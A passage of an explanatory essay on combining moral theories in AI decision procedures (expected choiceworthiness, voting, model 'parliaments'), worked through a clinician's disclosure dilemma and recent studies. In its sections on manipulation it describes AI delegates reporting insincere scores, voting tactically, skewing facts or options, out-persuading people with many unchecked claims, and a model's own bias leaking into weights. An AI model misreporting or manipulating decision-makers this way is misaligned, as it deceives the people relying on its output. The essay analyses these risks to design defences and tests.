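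The clinician's case suggests one reason for the instability. Suppose each theory has 100 points to divide among the options, and the system multiplies them by its credence in that theory. If every delegate backs its favourite option, telling now wins with 45 points. The confidentiality delegate can prevent this by backing the deadline, which then wins by 55 to 45. The care delegate can also prevent it by backing silence, which then wins by the same margin. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each delegate would prefer the other to give way. So when no theory has a majority, tactical voting can produce a compromise, but it can equally produce silence.

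Decisions that take several steps create another problem. In one of the grid worlds, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. With a standard training method, the utilitarian network voted for the lie because it was trained as if it would also control the next step. It then lost the next vote, so the agent lied but didn't push the man. This was worse than not lying according to the duty-based theory and no better according to the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by training each network to predict what the agent would actually do next.

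The deadline's utilitarian score of 60 depends on the same kind of prediction, that the clinician will tell the partner when the deadline passes. If the delegates vote again then, with the same scores for telling and silence, silence wins by 48 to 45. A confidentiality delegate could therefore agree to the deadline and expect to win the later vote. The clinic can prevent this by making the original decision binding.

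*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) notes that Ecoffet and Lehman's system represents each theory's preferences only as utilities and handles uncertain outcomes only by averaging them. A theory that says to avoid the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, couldn't vote sincerely in such a system.

### Changing the options, theories or wording

Whoever sets up the procedure can skew the result without using false scores. Leaving out the deadline makes silence win under MEC, as it did with the clinician's original scores. Adding options can also skew the result.

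Suppose someone adds a second version of silence in which the clinician also does some pointless paperwork, and every theory ranks it just below ordinary silence. Under the Borda count, ordinary silence now beats one more option on every theory, so its score rises to 1.90 and it wins, ahead of the deadline at 1.85 and telling now at 1.35. Under MEC without normalisation, adding the paperwork option changes nothing.

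Variance voting is vulnerable to a different addition. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent in the simplest trolley world a "doomsday" action that would harm a large number of people. The action scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the duty-based one, and the agent never chose it. But its utilitarian score shrank the normalised utilitarian preference for diverting the trolley, as the option of lying to the patient did in the clinician's case, so in many situations the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Nash voting was immune to this because the networks didn't put votes on an action that neither theory favoured.

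One fix is to remove any option that another option beats on every theory, which would eliminate both the paperwork and the doomsday action. Ecoffet and Lehman object that a theory with a tiny credence might favour the doomsday action, and the fix would then keep it. Someone trying to manipulate the result could add such a theory on purpose.

When theories vote with budgets, splitting one theory into two can also change the result. Suppose a vote costs the square of its strength, and each theory gets a budget in proportion to its credence. If all three delegates back their favourites, telling now gets √0.45, or 0.67, and silence gets √0.35, or 0.59. If someone splits the duty of confidentiality into two equally credible versions that both favour silence, their combined vote is 2 × √0.175, or 0.84, and silence wins. Ecoffet and Lehman give a similar example and avoid the problem by giving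 every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

The prompt's wording is the least visible way to skew the result. If someone prompts the model to defend a strict duty of confidentiality, the model can honestly give scores of 0, 0 and 100, and silence wins by 48 to 47. That is the same result the dishonest delegate got, but nobody looking only at the model's answer would find anything wrong.

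### Skewed arguments

Even if every delegate reports sincere scores, arguments can change a decision by influencing the clinician, the other delegates or whoever sets the credences. If the confidentiality delegate's arguments led the clinician to move 0.15 of credence from the utilitarian theory to the duty of confidentiality, the deadline and silence would tie at 63.

Delegates may differ in persuasive skill, and recent evidence suggests that saying more is a large part of that skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, raised agreement by about 14 points compared with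 a neutral chat. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and could earn bonuses, raised it by 8.3.

The 14-point effect was on agreement with a policy, not credence in a moral theory. It suggests that a delegate shifting credence by roughly 0.15 isn't far-fetched, but it doesn't show that a delegate could do so. The effects faded to about 2 points after five to ten months, too late to help a clinician who has to decide the same day.

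The models wrote 294 words per message on average and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People also rarely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt the persuader had lied.

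The study compared models with people, and neither argued from an ethical theory. But its finding about claims was true within both groups, so it probably matters for a parliament of models. If the model playing the confidentiality delegate writes three times as much as the others, the duty of confidentiality may gain influence unrelated to its credence.

A delegate can also skew the facts. Suppose the confidentiality delegate persuades the utilitarian delegate that the infection is mild and easy to cure. The utilitarian delegate might then sincerely score the three options almost equally, and without normalisation silence would win, as it did when the infection really was mild. The confidentiality delegate's own scores would be honest, so checking its row would not reveal the problem. Leaving out an option can be just as effective. An essay that weighs immediate disclosure against silence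 but never mentions a deadline could mislead the clinician even if every sentence is accurate.

Delegates in a debate may also sway each other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had models debate who was to blame in conflicts described on Reddit, and recorded which values the models appealed to. The overlap between two models' values rose by 30% to 60% when they started out disagreeing and then agreed, but by only 6% to 17% when they never agreed. The models that changed their verdicts therefore seem to have adopted some of the other model's reasons too. That may be good in a search for the right answer, but a utilitarian delegate that picks up the confidentiality delegate's values is no longer reporting utilitarian scores. Because the models in this study both debated and judged, the study doesn't show how easily a separate judge would be swayed.

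### Defences and what they leave open

**Sealed scores.** If delegates submit their scores without seeing anyone else's, the utilitarian delegate can't tailor its report to the confidentiality delegate's. But the confidentiality delegate can still exaggerate if it can guess the others' sincere scores. Hiding the credences as well helps. If they were 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, the report of 0, 0 and 100 would make telling now win with 49, against 47.4 for the deadline and 44.7 for silence. So a delegate that doesn't know the credences risks its worst outcome by lying. Ecoffet and Lehman's experiment with unknown opponents also suggests this. Sealing does little if one model answers for every theory, because the model can lower the deadline's score and raise silence's score in every row, which favours silence whatever the credences are.

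A fixed vote budget stops a delegate from claiming unlimited stakes, but the delegate can still spend all of it on a trivial preference, which is why Nash voting ignored the stakes in single decisions. A clinic could give each theory's delegate one budget for a whole year of cases, so that delegates had a reason to save votes for serious infections. They would then need to predict which cases were coming. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest that a delegate could learn to steer the agent into situations where other delegates have to use up their budgets, though they didn't test this.

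**Scoring before debate.** Collecting scores before the debate protects them from persuasion, but it also prevents delegates from correcting honest mistakes. If the debate reveals that the infection is more dangerous than the utilitarian delegate estimated, its score for the deadline should change. The clinic could allow changes after the debate only when a delegate names the new fact behind them, and a person could check that fact. The debate could still sway a clinician who reads it and then adjusts the credences. Limiting every delegate to the same number of claims would at least reduce the advantage of writing more.

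Someone with no role in scoring could set the list of options, merge near-duplicates and remove any option that is worse than another on every theory. This would have blocked the paperwork trick. But that person could omit the deadline, and a parliament whose delegates can't propose options loses one of its main advantages over a formula. As a compromise, delegates could propose options until a cut-off, and every rejection would require a written reason. This wouldn't prevent abuse but would make it easier to spot.

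If all delegates argue from the same statement of facts about the infection, the patient and the partner, none of them can win by inventing or omitting a fact. The clinic could also delete any factual claim that isn't in the statement before the clinician reads the arguments, which seems wise given how rarely people noticed false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But whoever writes the statement can still invent or omit facts. If it wrongly calls the infection mild, all three theories will score the wrong case, and their agreement about the facts will make the mistake harder to notice.

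## Where should the weights on the theories come from?

Even if every delegate is honest and argues from the same facts, the credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 in the clinician's sums are still unexplained. They don't have to be exact. If care ethics keeps its 0.20 and the utilitarian theory and the duty of confidentiality split the rest, MEC selects the deadline as long as the credence in the utilitarian theory is between 0.30 and about 0.67. MEC selects silence below that range and telling now above it.

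### Stated beliefs and surveys

The most direct source of the weights is the person who has to decide. Few clinicians could say whether their credence in a theory is 0.35 or 0.45, but they might be able to give a range that wide, and talking it through could help. Szabo and Modgil imagine Sally planning a holiday with an AI assistant called PAL. She prefers Malaga to Lanzarote because of the carbon footprint, which they treat as a consequentialist argument. PAL reminds her that she has previously preferred places with better-value hotels, which they treat as a duty-based argument. Sally answers that sustainability matters more this time because she will spend little time in the hotel, and PAL stores what it has learned about her values to use later.

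The example shows how hard it is to infer credences from a conversation. Sally's reason is a fact about her holiday that makes a good hotel less valuable on almost any theory. She hasn't become more confident in consequentialism. If PAL recorded that she had, the higher credence could later affect a decision about whether to break a promise. PAL also chooses which of her past decisions to mention, which gives it some influence over the answer.

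A hospital could instead set the same credences for all its clinicians. Patients in the same situation would then get the same treatment, and outsiders could see the numbers and dispute them. But a hospital that fears lawsuits might raise the weight on confidentiality even if no one there had come to find the duty more plausible.

A survey bases the weights on more people's judgment. But the survey behind Takeshita and colleagues' equal weights covered only three families of theory, and care ethics wasn't one of them. A survey that asks only for people's favourite theory also misses their credences in the others. Suppose every clinician in a hospital has credences of 0.40 in the utilitarian theory, 0.35 in confidentiality and 0.25 in care ethics. The deadline wins on those credences, with 66.5 against 51.25 for silence and 40 for telling now. But every clinician would name utilitarianism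 as their favourite, so the survey's weights would make telling now win. Asking each person for their credences and averaging them avoids this.

Philosophers know the arguments better than the public, so there is reason to trust them if a credence is supposed to be the probability that a theory is right. If it is supposed to give the people affected by a system a fair say in what it does, the public is the better group to ask. But 45% support for a theory doesn't make it 45% likely to be right. Szabo and Modgil point out that members of the public have rarely met the dilemmas in such studies in everyday life, so they may be unsure of their answers and want to hear arguments first.

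### Credences that depend on the case

Szabo and Modgil think credences from generic scenarios need adjusting for each case. Their main example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room contains extremely scarce insulin, and the other an unconscious patient who will die without help. FROBO can fight only one fire. Its duty-based rule is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favours the patient. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin because FROBO predicts that the blockade will last. But FROBO has little time and computing power, and a more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade will probably end soon.

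FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the duty-based theory. For each theory and each option, Szabo and Modgil add a number, above 0 and at most 1, for how well the theory copes with the context. The calculation is

adjusted credence = initial credence × context number, rescaled so that the credences for that option sum to 1

Utilitarianism gets a context number of 0.1 for the insulin room, where its calculation is unreliable, and all the other context numbers are 1. Multiplying the credences by the context numbers gives 0.06 and 0.4 for the insulin room, which become 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. The credences for the patient's room stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious version uses the smaller of the credence and the context number instead of their product, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the insulin room after rescaling.

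The utilitarian theory scores the insulin 1 and the patient 0, and the duty-based theory scores them 0 and 3. With the cautious version, the sums are 0.2 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, so FROBO saves the patient. It would also have saved the patient without any adjustment, because the sums under the initial credences are 0.6 and 1.2.

Context can also count against rules. If a park bans vehicles to protect pedestrians and an ambulance needs to drive in to reach an injured person, whoever wrote the rule clearly didn't foresee the situation. Szabo and Modgil think credence in some rule-based theories should fall in such cases.

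However, FROBO's problem is uncertainty about the facts. A utilitarian who doesn't know whether the blockade will last can average over the possibilities, which lowers the score for saving the insulin without changing the credence in utilitarianism. One defence of the adjustment is that a small robot may not be able to do that calculation well either, so cutting the credence is a simpler substitute.

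But the substitute can go badly wrong. Suppose nobody can predict how much harm the clinician's silence would do, so the utilitarian theory gets a context number of 0.1 for silence and 1 for the other options. The credences that apply to silence become about 0.08, 0.59 and 0.34, and silence's sum rises from 48 to 80.7, far above the deadline's 64.5. Silence gains because the uncertainty reduces the weight of the utilitarian theory, which scores it 0. Applying the same context number to all three options wouldn't single out silence, but silence would still win if that number were below about 0.39.

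Using different credences for different options can also make a robot choose an option that every theory ranks below another. In another version of the example, FROBO has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which tells it to calculate the consequences of each action, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which tells it to follow rules in familiar situations and calculate in new ones. Act utilitarianism scores the insulin 1 and the patient 0, and two-level utilitarianism scores them 4 and 3. FROBO's calculations are very unreliable, but two-level utilitarianism has a rule for the patient's room, so FROBO doesn't need to calculate there to follow that theory. Its credence in two-level utilitarianism therefore rises to 0.87 for that room. The credence-weighted score is 2.61 for the patient and 2.2 for the insulin, so FROBO saves the patient although both theories score the insulin higher.

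This breaks the weak Pareto principle, the condition in Arrow's theorem that a unanimous preference must carry over to the overall ranking. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can break it with either kind of adjustment, but they don't think this is a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department at the University of California, Berkeley, but a lower rate overall, because they more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

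The Berkeley comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. The overall figure there was misleading and the figures for each department were fairer, so by the same reasoning FROBO should follow the preference that both theories share. FROBO's result also depends on where a theory's scale starts, whereas ordinary MEC's doesn't. If two-level utilitarianism scored the rooms 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the gap would be the same, but the insulin would win by 1 to 0.

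Szabo and Modgil also prove that the right context numbers can turn any initial credences into any others, so whoever chooses the context numbers effectively chooses the credences. They don't claim that people do or should adjust their credences in either of these ways.

### Asking the model

A clinic might let the model choose the context numbers or ask it how plausible each theory is, but the answer would depend on the model. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) had three small open models judge everyday dilemmas from either a utilitarian or a duty-based perspective. Without intervention, the models named the utilitarian perspective in 61% (Llama-2), 82% (Vicuna) and 59% (Yi-1.5) of their usable answers. Naming a theory isn't the same as having a credence in it, but if the clinician kept 0.20 for care ethics and divided the rest in Vicuna's proportions, telling now would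 come within about a point of beating the deadline option.

When one model supplies both the arguments and the weights, the procedure is circular, because the model's default view can affect the result twice. In the clinician's case, the default view favours silence. For example, that view could make up 10% of every answer, and the model could also move 0.10 of credence from the utilitarian theory to the duty of confidentiality because it rates its own arguments for confidentiality as stronger.

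| | B: deadline | C: silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers, original credences | 64.5 | 48 | B |
| 10% leakage only | 60.05 | 53.2 | B |
| Shifted credences only | 63.5 | 58 | B |
| Both | 59.15 | 62.2 | C |

Neither error is large enough to change the decision on its own. Asking the model to check its credences against its arguments wouldn't reveal the problem, since both are biased in the same direction. The clinic could at least set the credences before the model sees the case, so that the model can't choose them to suit the outcome.

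### Weighting theories by agreement

An automated system could also give more weight to theories whose answers agree. Dubey and colleagues did this in AMULED, which fine-tunes an agent with moral feedback from a language model. GPT-4o-mini answers in the role of five "moral clusters": consequentialist, duty-based, virtue, care and social justice ethics. The consequentialist cluster includes egoism as well as utilitarianism. In each situation, GPT-4o-mini divides 100% of each cluster's belief among the available actions. AMULED combines the five answers into one moral reward per action. The agent also loses reward for straying from what it learned in its original training.

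The researchers tested AMULED in two simple simulations. In Finding Milk, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to reach milk. Five crying babies and six sleeping babies are on the grid, and the robot soothes a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by entering its square. In Driving and Rescuing, an agent drives on a five-lane road for 300 steps. It should avoid other cars, change lanes as little as possible, and rescue grandmothers trapped in the traffic by driving through their positions.

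Dubey and colleagues compared AMULED with agents trained only on the main goal, agents with hand-written rewards for the moral goals, and agents trained on simulated human feedback, which came from programs that followed ethical rules.

In Finding Milk, AMULED did better than the simulated human feedback, but the hand-written rewards did best. GPT-4o-mini sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right and classed waking it as wrong, but still moved right to get closer to the milk. In Driving and Rescuing, the hand-written rewards produced the most rescues, but also excessive lane changes and collisions. The simulated human feedback led to about 10 rescues and 4 collisions on average. AMULED rescued more grandmothers and still drove reasonably well, though it had more collisions than an agent trained only to avoid them.

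AMULED also met most of the moral goals better than majority voting, averaging the beliefs, or using the highest belief in each action, with lane changes the exception. However, the simulations' moral goals were fixed in advance and fairly uncontroversial. The results suggest that the combined reward leads agents towards goals that most people share, but not that the weights on the theories are right.

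The choice of role clearly affected how the agents behaved. The consequentialist agent tended not to change lanes and rescued fewer grandmothers than the others. When told only to "behave as a moral agent", GPT-4o-mini woke more babies and soothed fewer than the five clusters did. A model's own mixture of theories can therefore give very different results from asking it about each theory separately.

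### Are theories like sensors?

AMULED's method comes from engineering, where systems combine readings from several sensors to find out what is broken. The sensors all measure the same thing, so if four thermometers in a room show 20 degrees and a fifth shows 35, the fifth is probably faulty. Dubey and colleagues treat ethical theories as sensors of this kind.

But a utilitarian and a defender of confidentiality disagree about what matters, even if the utilitarian has measured well-being perfectly. If one of several rival theories is right, it could easily be the one that disagrees with the rest. Someone who thinks each theory captures part of a single moral truth could still treat the theories like sensors and raise their credence in those that agree. Even then, the theories' verdicts would need to be independent, and here a single model produces all of them.

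The last step of AMULED's method is Dempster's rule, from a theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. When each source divides its belief among single options, the rule multiplies the sources' beliefs in each option and rescales the products to sum to 1. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed in a famous example that this can go wrong when sources conflict. In his example, two sources each give 99% to a different option and 1% to a third. Here it is with the clinician's options:

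| | A: tell now | B: deadline | C: silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian answer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Confidentiality answer | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| With AMULED's correction | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 |

Dempster's rule gives the deadline 100% although both sources gave it only 1%. The deadline is a sensible compromise in this case, but the rule would do the same for lying to the patient if that were the option with 1% from both sources. The rule also excludes any option to which one source gives 0, however little credence the clinician has in that source's theory.

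AMULED first measures how far each answer is from the others, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The further an answer is from the rest, the less weight it gets. AMULED multiplies this weight by a measure of how spread out the answer is, so a theory that firmly favours one action counts for less than one that is nearly undecided. It then averages the answers with these weights and applies Dempster's rule to copies of the average instead of to the conflicting answers themselves.

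This avoids Zadeh's result. The two sources are equally far from each other and equally firm, so each gets a weight of one half. The average is 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, and combining two copies of it gives the last row of the table. But the deadline has gone from certain to practically impossible, and the two favourites are tied.

A theory that disagrees with the others gets less weight. Suppose four clusters give 80% to one action and 20% to another, and the fifth gives the reverse. The fifth is four times as far from the others, on average, as each of them is. Its weight is therefore 1/17, or about 6%, compared with 20% under a simple average. As long as the other four agree exactly, the fifth gets this same weight whether it disagrees slightly or completely.

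The weighted average gives the majority's action 76%. AMULED then combines five copies of that average as if they were independent pieces of evidence, which raises the 76% to 99.7%, so the agent gets almost no reward for the dissenter's action.

In the clinician's case, the utilitarian theory disagrees with the other two. If we turn each theory's scores into beliefs by dividing them by their sum, AMULED gives weights of 0.21 to the utilitarian theory, 0.35 to confidentiality and 0.44 to care ethics. The deadline still wins, but the theory the clinician finds most credible has lost more than half of its weight, and the one they find least credible now has the most.

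Leakage would make this worse. Answers that contain more of the model's default view also tend to be more alike, so a theory that the model represents faithfully can lose weight to theories that it represents badly. This is even harder to justify than discounting a theory because the model argues for it badly.

### Pulling models towards a consensus

The comparison with sensors works better when several models judge a case under the same theory, because they are then answering the same question. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. Several models read summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit and scored how acceptable each was, from 0 to 1, under five theories, including utilitarianism and duty-based ethics.

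The method assumes that each dilemma is either acceptable or unacceptable under a given theory. It starts with a guess about how reliable each model is and estimates the right answers from the models' scores. It then uses those answers to update the reliability estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle. Models whose scores clearly and consistently separate acceptable from unacceptable cases get more influence.

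To test this, the researchers added a fake model that gave random scores of 0 or 1. When they simply averaged the scores, the fake model agreed with the result more than any real model did, because its extreme scores dominated the average. With their own method, the fake model had little effect.

However, each model gets a single reliability estimate for all five theories. One model, Moonshot, agreed closely with the consensus on justice (an F1 agreement score of 83 out of 100) but much less on duty-based ethics (59). A model that is reliable on justice can therefore also strongly influence what counts as the duty-based answer.

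The researchers then trained outliers to match the consensus. They added new copies of the tokens that spell a theory's name, then trained the model's internal representation of those copies and a small added output layer. Llama2-13B's agreement with the consensus of four models rose from 38 to 59 on duty-based ethics and from 42 to 50 on utilitarianism. When the researchers added Moonshot to the group, the gains shrank to about 6 points each. In a group of four Llama models that agreed little with one another, the training slightly lowered the outlier's agreement with the consensus.

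Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence, not correctness, and they distinguish a plausible minority view from a misunderstanding. They take improved agreement as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. But agreement could also improve because a model learned to match a bias that the other models share. In the clinician's case, one model recommended telling now. If most of the models wrongly thought that utilitarianism favours silence there, this training would push that model towards their mistake.

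The study also found that the correlation between theories' scores was about 0.83 for justice and virtue but 0.55 for duty-based ethics and utilitarianism. A system that weighted theories by agreement would therefore tend to favour justice and virtue, partly because the models score them so similarly.

### Setting the weights inside the network

Once someone has chosen the weights, a model still has to follow them. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan and colleagues first tried stating the weights on utilitarianism and duty-based ethics in the prompt. The results missed the target weights by an average of about 15 percentage points for Llama-2 and 17 for Vicuna, both small models from 2023.

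They then changed the models' internal activity. They looked for layers where the same components respond to both theories but pass their signals on to different units. Blocking the signals to one theory's units pushed the model towards the other theory. By comparing the model's activity under the two kinds of blocking, they found one direction that represented utilitarianism and another that represented duty. As the model writes, the method makes the smallest change to its activity that satisfies

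pull towards duty − pull towards utilitarianism = log(weight on duty / weight on utilitarianism)

For weights of 0.7 on utilitarianism and 0.3 on duty, the right-hand side is about −0.85. This method's average error across eleven settings was about 2 points for Llama-2, 5 for Vicuna and 9 for Yi-1.5.

These errors concern which theory the text names. The answers begin "From a" and then name a perspective. One measure compares the probability that the next word is the start of "utilitarianism" with the probability that it is the start of "deontology" (duty-based ethics). Another is the share of answers that mention only the utilitarian perspective. Yuan and colleagues chose these measures because even human judges find it hard to say how utilitarian an answer is. But the method also partly relies on the names, because it identifies each theory's units by how strongly they match the first token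 of its name.

A weight of 0.7 therefore means that about 70% of the answers name utilitarianism as their theory, not that any single answer gives utilitarianism 70% of the weight. For the clinician, this is closer to drawing a theory at random than to MEC. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a model that argued faithfully for whichever theory it named would recommend telling now about 70% of the time and silence about 30%. It might never recommend the deadline, which neither theory ranks first.

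An argument labeled with a theory's name also doesn't always follow that theory. Yuan and colleagues asked people to judge 100 answers from each of two models, and the justification matched the named perspective in 81% of Llama-2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. If the other 19% of Llama-2's justifications came from the opposite theory, and this happened equally often in both directions, a setting of 70% utilitarian would produce utilitarian arguments only about 62% of the time.

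## How can the procedure be tested without an answer key?

Suppose the clinic has faithful scores on one scale and has settled the credences. It still needs to test whether the whole procedure works, but nobody knows the correct decision in the clinician's case.

### The trouble with majority verdicts

Researchers usually treat people's verdicts as the answer key. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on language models' moral competence and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 checked whether a verdict was reasonable even if it didn't match the reference.

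An answer key taken from clinicians' most common choice is circular when the procedure being tested is supposed to handle disagreement. Suppose 100 clinicians each name their favourite option, and 45 choose telling now, 35 silence and 20 the deadline. The key is then telling now, and a procedure that recommends the deadline fails. But the key itself comes from an aggregation rule, in which the option with the most votes wins, so the test measures only whether the procedure agrees with that rule.

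Snoswell and colleagues make a more general version of this objection. Different methods of combining a group's judgments give different answers, and there is no way to choose among the methods. The combined judgments can contradict each other even when each person's judgments are consistent. Suppose three clinicians are deciding whether to warn the partner. The first thinks that the partner has a claim to a warning and that such a claim outweighs confidentiality, so she would disclose. The second accepts the claim but thinks confidentiality outweighs it, and the third thinks such a claim would outweigh confidentiality but that this partner doesn't have one, so both oppose disclosure. Most accept the claim and most think such a claim outweighs confidentiality, but most oppose disclosure.

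An answer key based on majority opinion may also reward models for siding with the majority, which they already tend to do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' advice on real dilemmas with people's judgments. The advice matched those judgments when people mostly agreed, but when people disagreed, it leaned towards the majority opinion and relied on a narrower set of values.

Haas and colleagues raise a different worry in a 2026 *Nature* article, described in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that quotes co-author and philosopher Joshua May. They distinguish moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Most published test questions and the commentary on them are in models' training data, so a correct answer may come from memory. Medical ethics courses often discuss cases like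 the clinician's, so a model could recommend a deadline because textbooks do. The article proposes testing models with new cases and varying both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, a lie to one's spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

Snoswell and colleagues suggest judging models as we judge each other, by whether they are reasonable. A reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. None of the 69 papers had checked whether a model's stated reasons actually produced its verdict. In a procedure like MEC, we know how the scores produce the verdict, but not whether the arguments produced the scores.

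### Seven tests

The clinic can run all of these tests on the clinician's case without knowing which option is right.

| Test | What the clinic does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a credence | Raises the utilitarian credence from 0 to 1 while the other two keep their proportions | The choice moves from silence to the deadline to telling now, and never back |
| Split a theory | Enters the utilitarian theory twice, with a credence of 0.225 each time | The sums stay at 45, 64.5 and 48 |
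| Reorder | Lists the options and the theories in every possible order | Each theory's ranking and the decision stay the same |
| Remove the name | Deletes "utilitarian" from the prompt but keeps the principle of producing the most well-being | The ranking is still telling now, deadline, silence |
| Ask specialists | Has experts in each theory read the model's answers | They accept the model's rankings about as often as each other's |
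| Disturb the scores | Adds errors of the size that the model usually makes | The deadline wins at least 90% of the time, or the system refers the case to a person |
| Change a relevant fact | Says that the patient has asked the clinician to tell his partner at once | Telling now wins |

Without the last test, a useless system could do well. Software that always recommended silence would give the same answer when the credences, order or names changed, or when a theory was split.

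One test is to raise the credence in a theory and check that the procedure doesn't switch to an option that the theory ranks lower. With fixed scores, MEC always passes. As the utilitarian credence rises, every option's sum moves towards its utilitarian score, so an option can overtake another only if the utilitarian theory prefers it. In the clinician's case, the choice switches at utilitarian credences of about 0.24 and 0.63. One voting method failed this test in the earlier case of the military commander.

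MEC can also fail the test if the scores change with the credences. That could happen if the prompt mentions the credences, or if extra utilitarian delegates change how a debate goes. The clinic should therefore test the whole system, with the model generating new answers each time, not just the formula.

**Splitting a theory.** MFT fails this test because splitting utilitarianism makes the duty of confidentiality the favourite theory. Dubey and colleagues' method of weighting theories by agreement also fails. It gave a lone dissenter among five theories about 6% of the weight. Entering the dissenting theory twice raises its combined weight to 20%, because the two copies agree exactly and so each looks less isolated.

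Under MEC, any change between runs must come from the model. If the model gives the deadline 60 points the first time and 70 the second, the deadline's sum rises from 64.5 to 66.75. This change is harmless here, and it gives the clinic an easy estimate of how noisy the scores are.

**Reordering.** After training for consistency, the small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues studied still flipped 6.6% of its verdicts on difficult dilemmas. If each of the clinician's three theories had an independent 6.6% chance of a flip, the chance of at least one flip would be 18.5%. At the untrained model's flip rate, that chance would be 37%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the model wasn't arguing from assigned theories in that test. In a parliament, the clinic also has to vary who speaks first, since speaking order strongly affected GPT-4.1's verdicts in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's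 debates.

### Names and wording

A model that ranks the options correctly only when it sees the word "utilitarian" may be repeating what people usually say about utilitarians. The clinic can test this by describing the principle without its name. It can also attach the wrong name, for example by calling the duty of confidentiality "utilitarian". The ranking should still follow the principle. If it follows the label instead, the model probably isn't applying the principle.

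Removing a name is one kind of rewording, and two recent studies of rewording reached opposite conclusions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In each job, an AI agent had to choose whether to take a particular action, and both choices were defensible. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill.

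The researchers wrote each scenario in five ways without changing any morally relevant detail. They also raised the stakes in five steps, in this case from a contained breach to poison reaching a wildlife reserve and a school. They ran every combination 100 times. With the stakes held fixed, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three jobs, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another.

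The 99-point shift is the largest, not a typical one, and a forced choice between two defensible options may be unusually easy to sway. But the clinician's choice is also hard, so the result is relevant to the clinic. Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, also shifted results by up to 48 points, so the clinic has to test the model with the settings it will use.

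Libert and colleagues also explain how to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose the clinic words its request in five ways and runs each version 100 times, and the system recommends telling now in 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 80% of the runs. The variance between these shares is 0.065. Random sampling alone would produce a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.0025. Subtracting this leaves 0.0625, so wording typically moves the share by √0.0625, or 25 percentage points.

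Two more of their conditions apply to the clinician's case. First, a model should switch its verdict at most once as the stakes rise along a single dimension. If the infection threatened two people, then five, then ten, the utilitarian answer should never move away from disclosure. Second, a model should choose an option when everyone affected prefers it and the relevant authorities permit it, which is the idea behind changing a relevant fact in the table.

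Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, are more optimistic. They had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then repeat the task with distractions added, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same, as measured by a fixed formula for similarity of meaning. The researchers didn't want to use a model as the judge, because they would first have to know that it could recognise morally relevant features, which is what they were testing.

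Both studies could be right, because a model may notice the danger to the partner and the patient's trust in every version of the case and still weigh them differently each time. The clinician's scores would show this, but a list of features wouldn't. The stable lists are therefore more reassuring for a clinician who wants to read arguments than for someone using software that adds up numbers.

### Asking specialists

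Testing whether the answers fit the theories requires human judgment, but only about one theory at a time. A care ethicist only has to know whether care ethics favours the deadline, not whether the deadline is right.

Researchers have occasionally run a moral Turing test, in which people try to tell a model's moral judgments from a human's. Snoswell and colleagues found seven papers that used one. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* suggests making the test harder by using passages written by people trained in ethics, such as philosophy graduates.

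For the clinic, each specialist could read 20 answers to different cases, half by the model and half by other specialists in the same theory, all edited to a similar length, and judge whether each ranking follows from the theory. The model's acceptance rate should be compared with the rate for other specialists' answers, not with 100%, because care ethicists disagree among themselves, including about the clinician's third row. If they accept 70% of each other's rankings and 68% of the model's, the model has passed.

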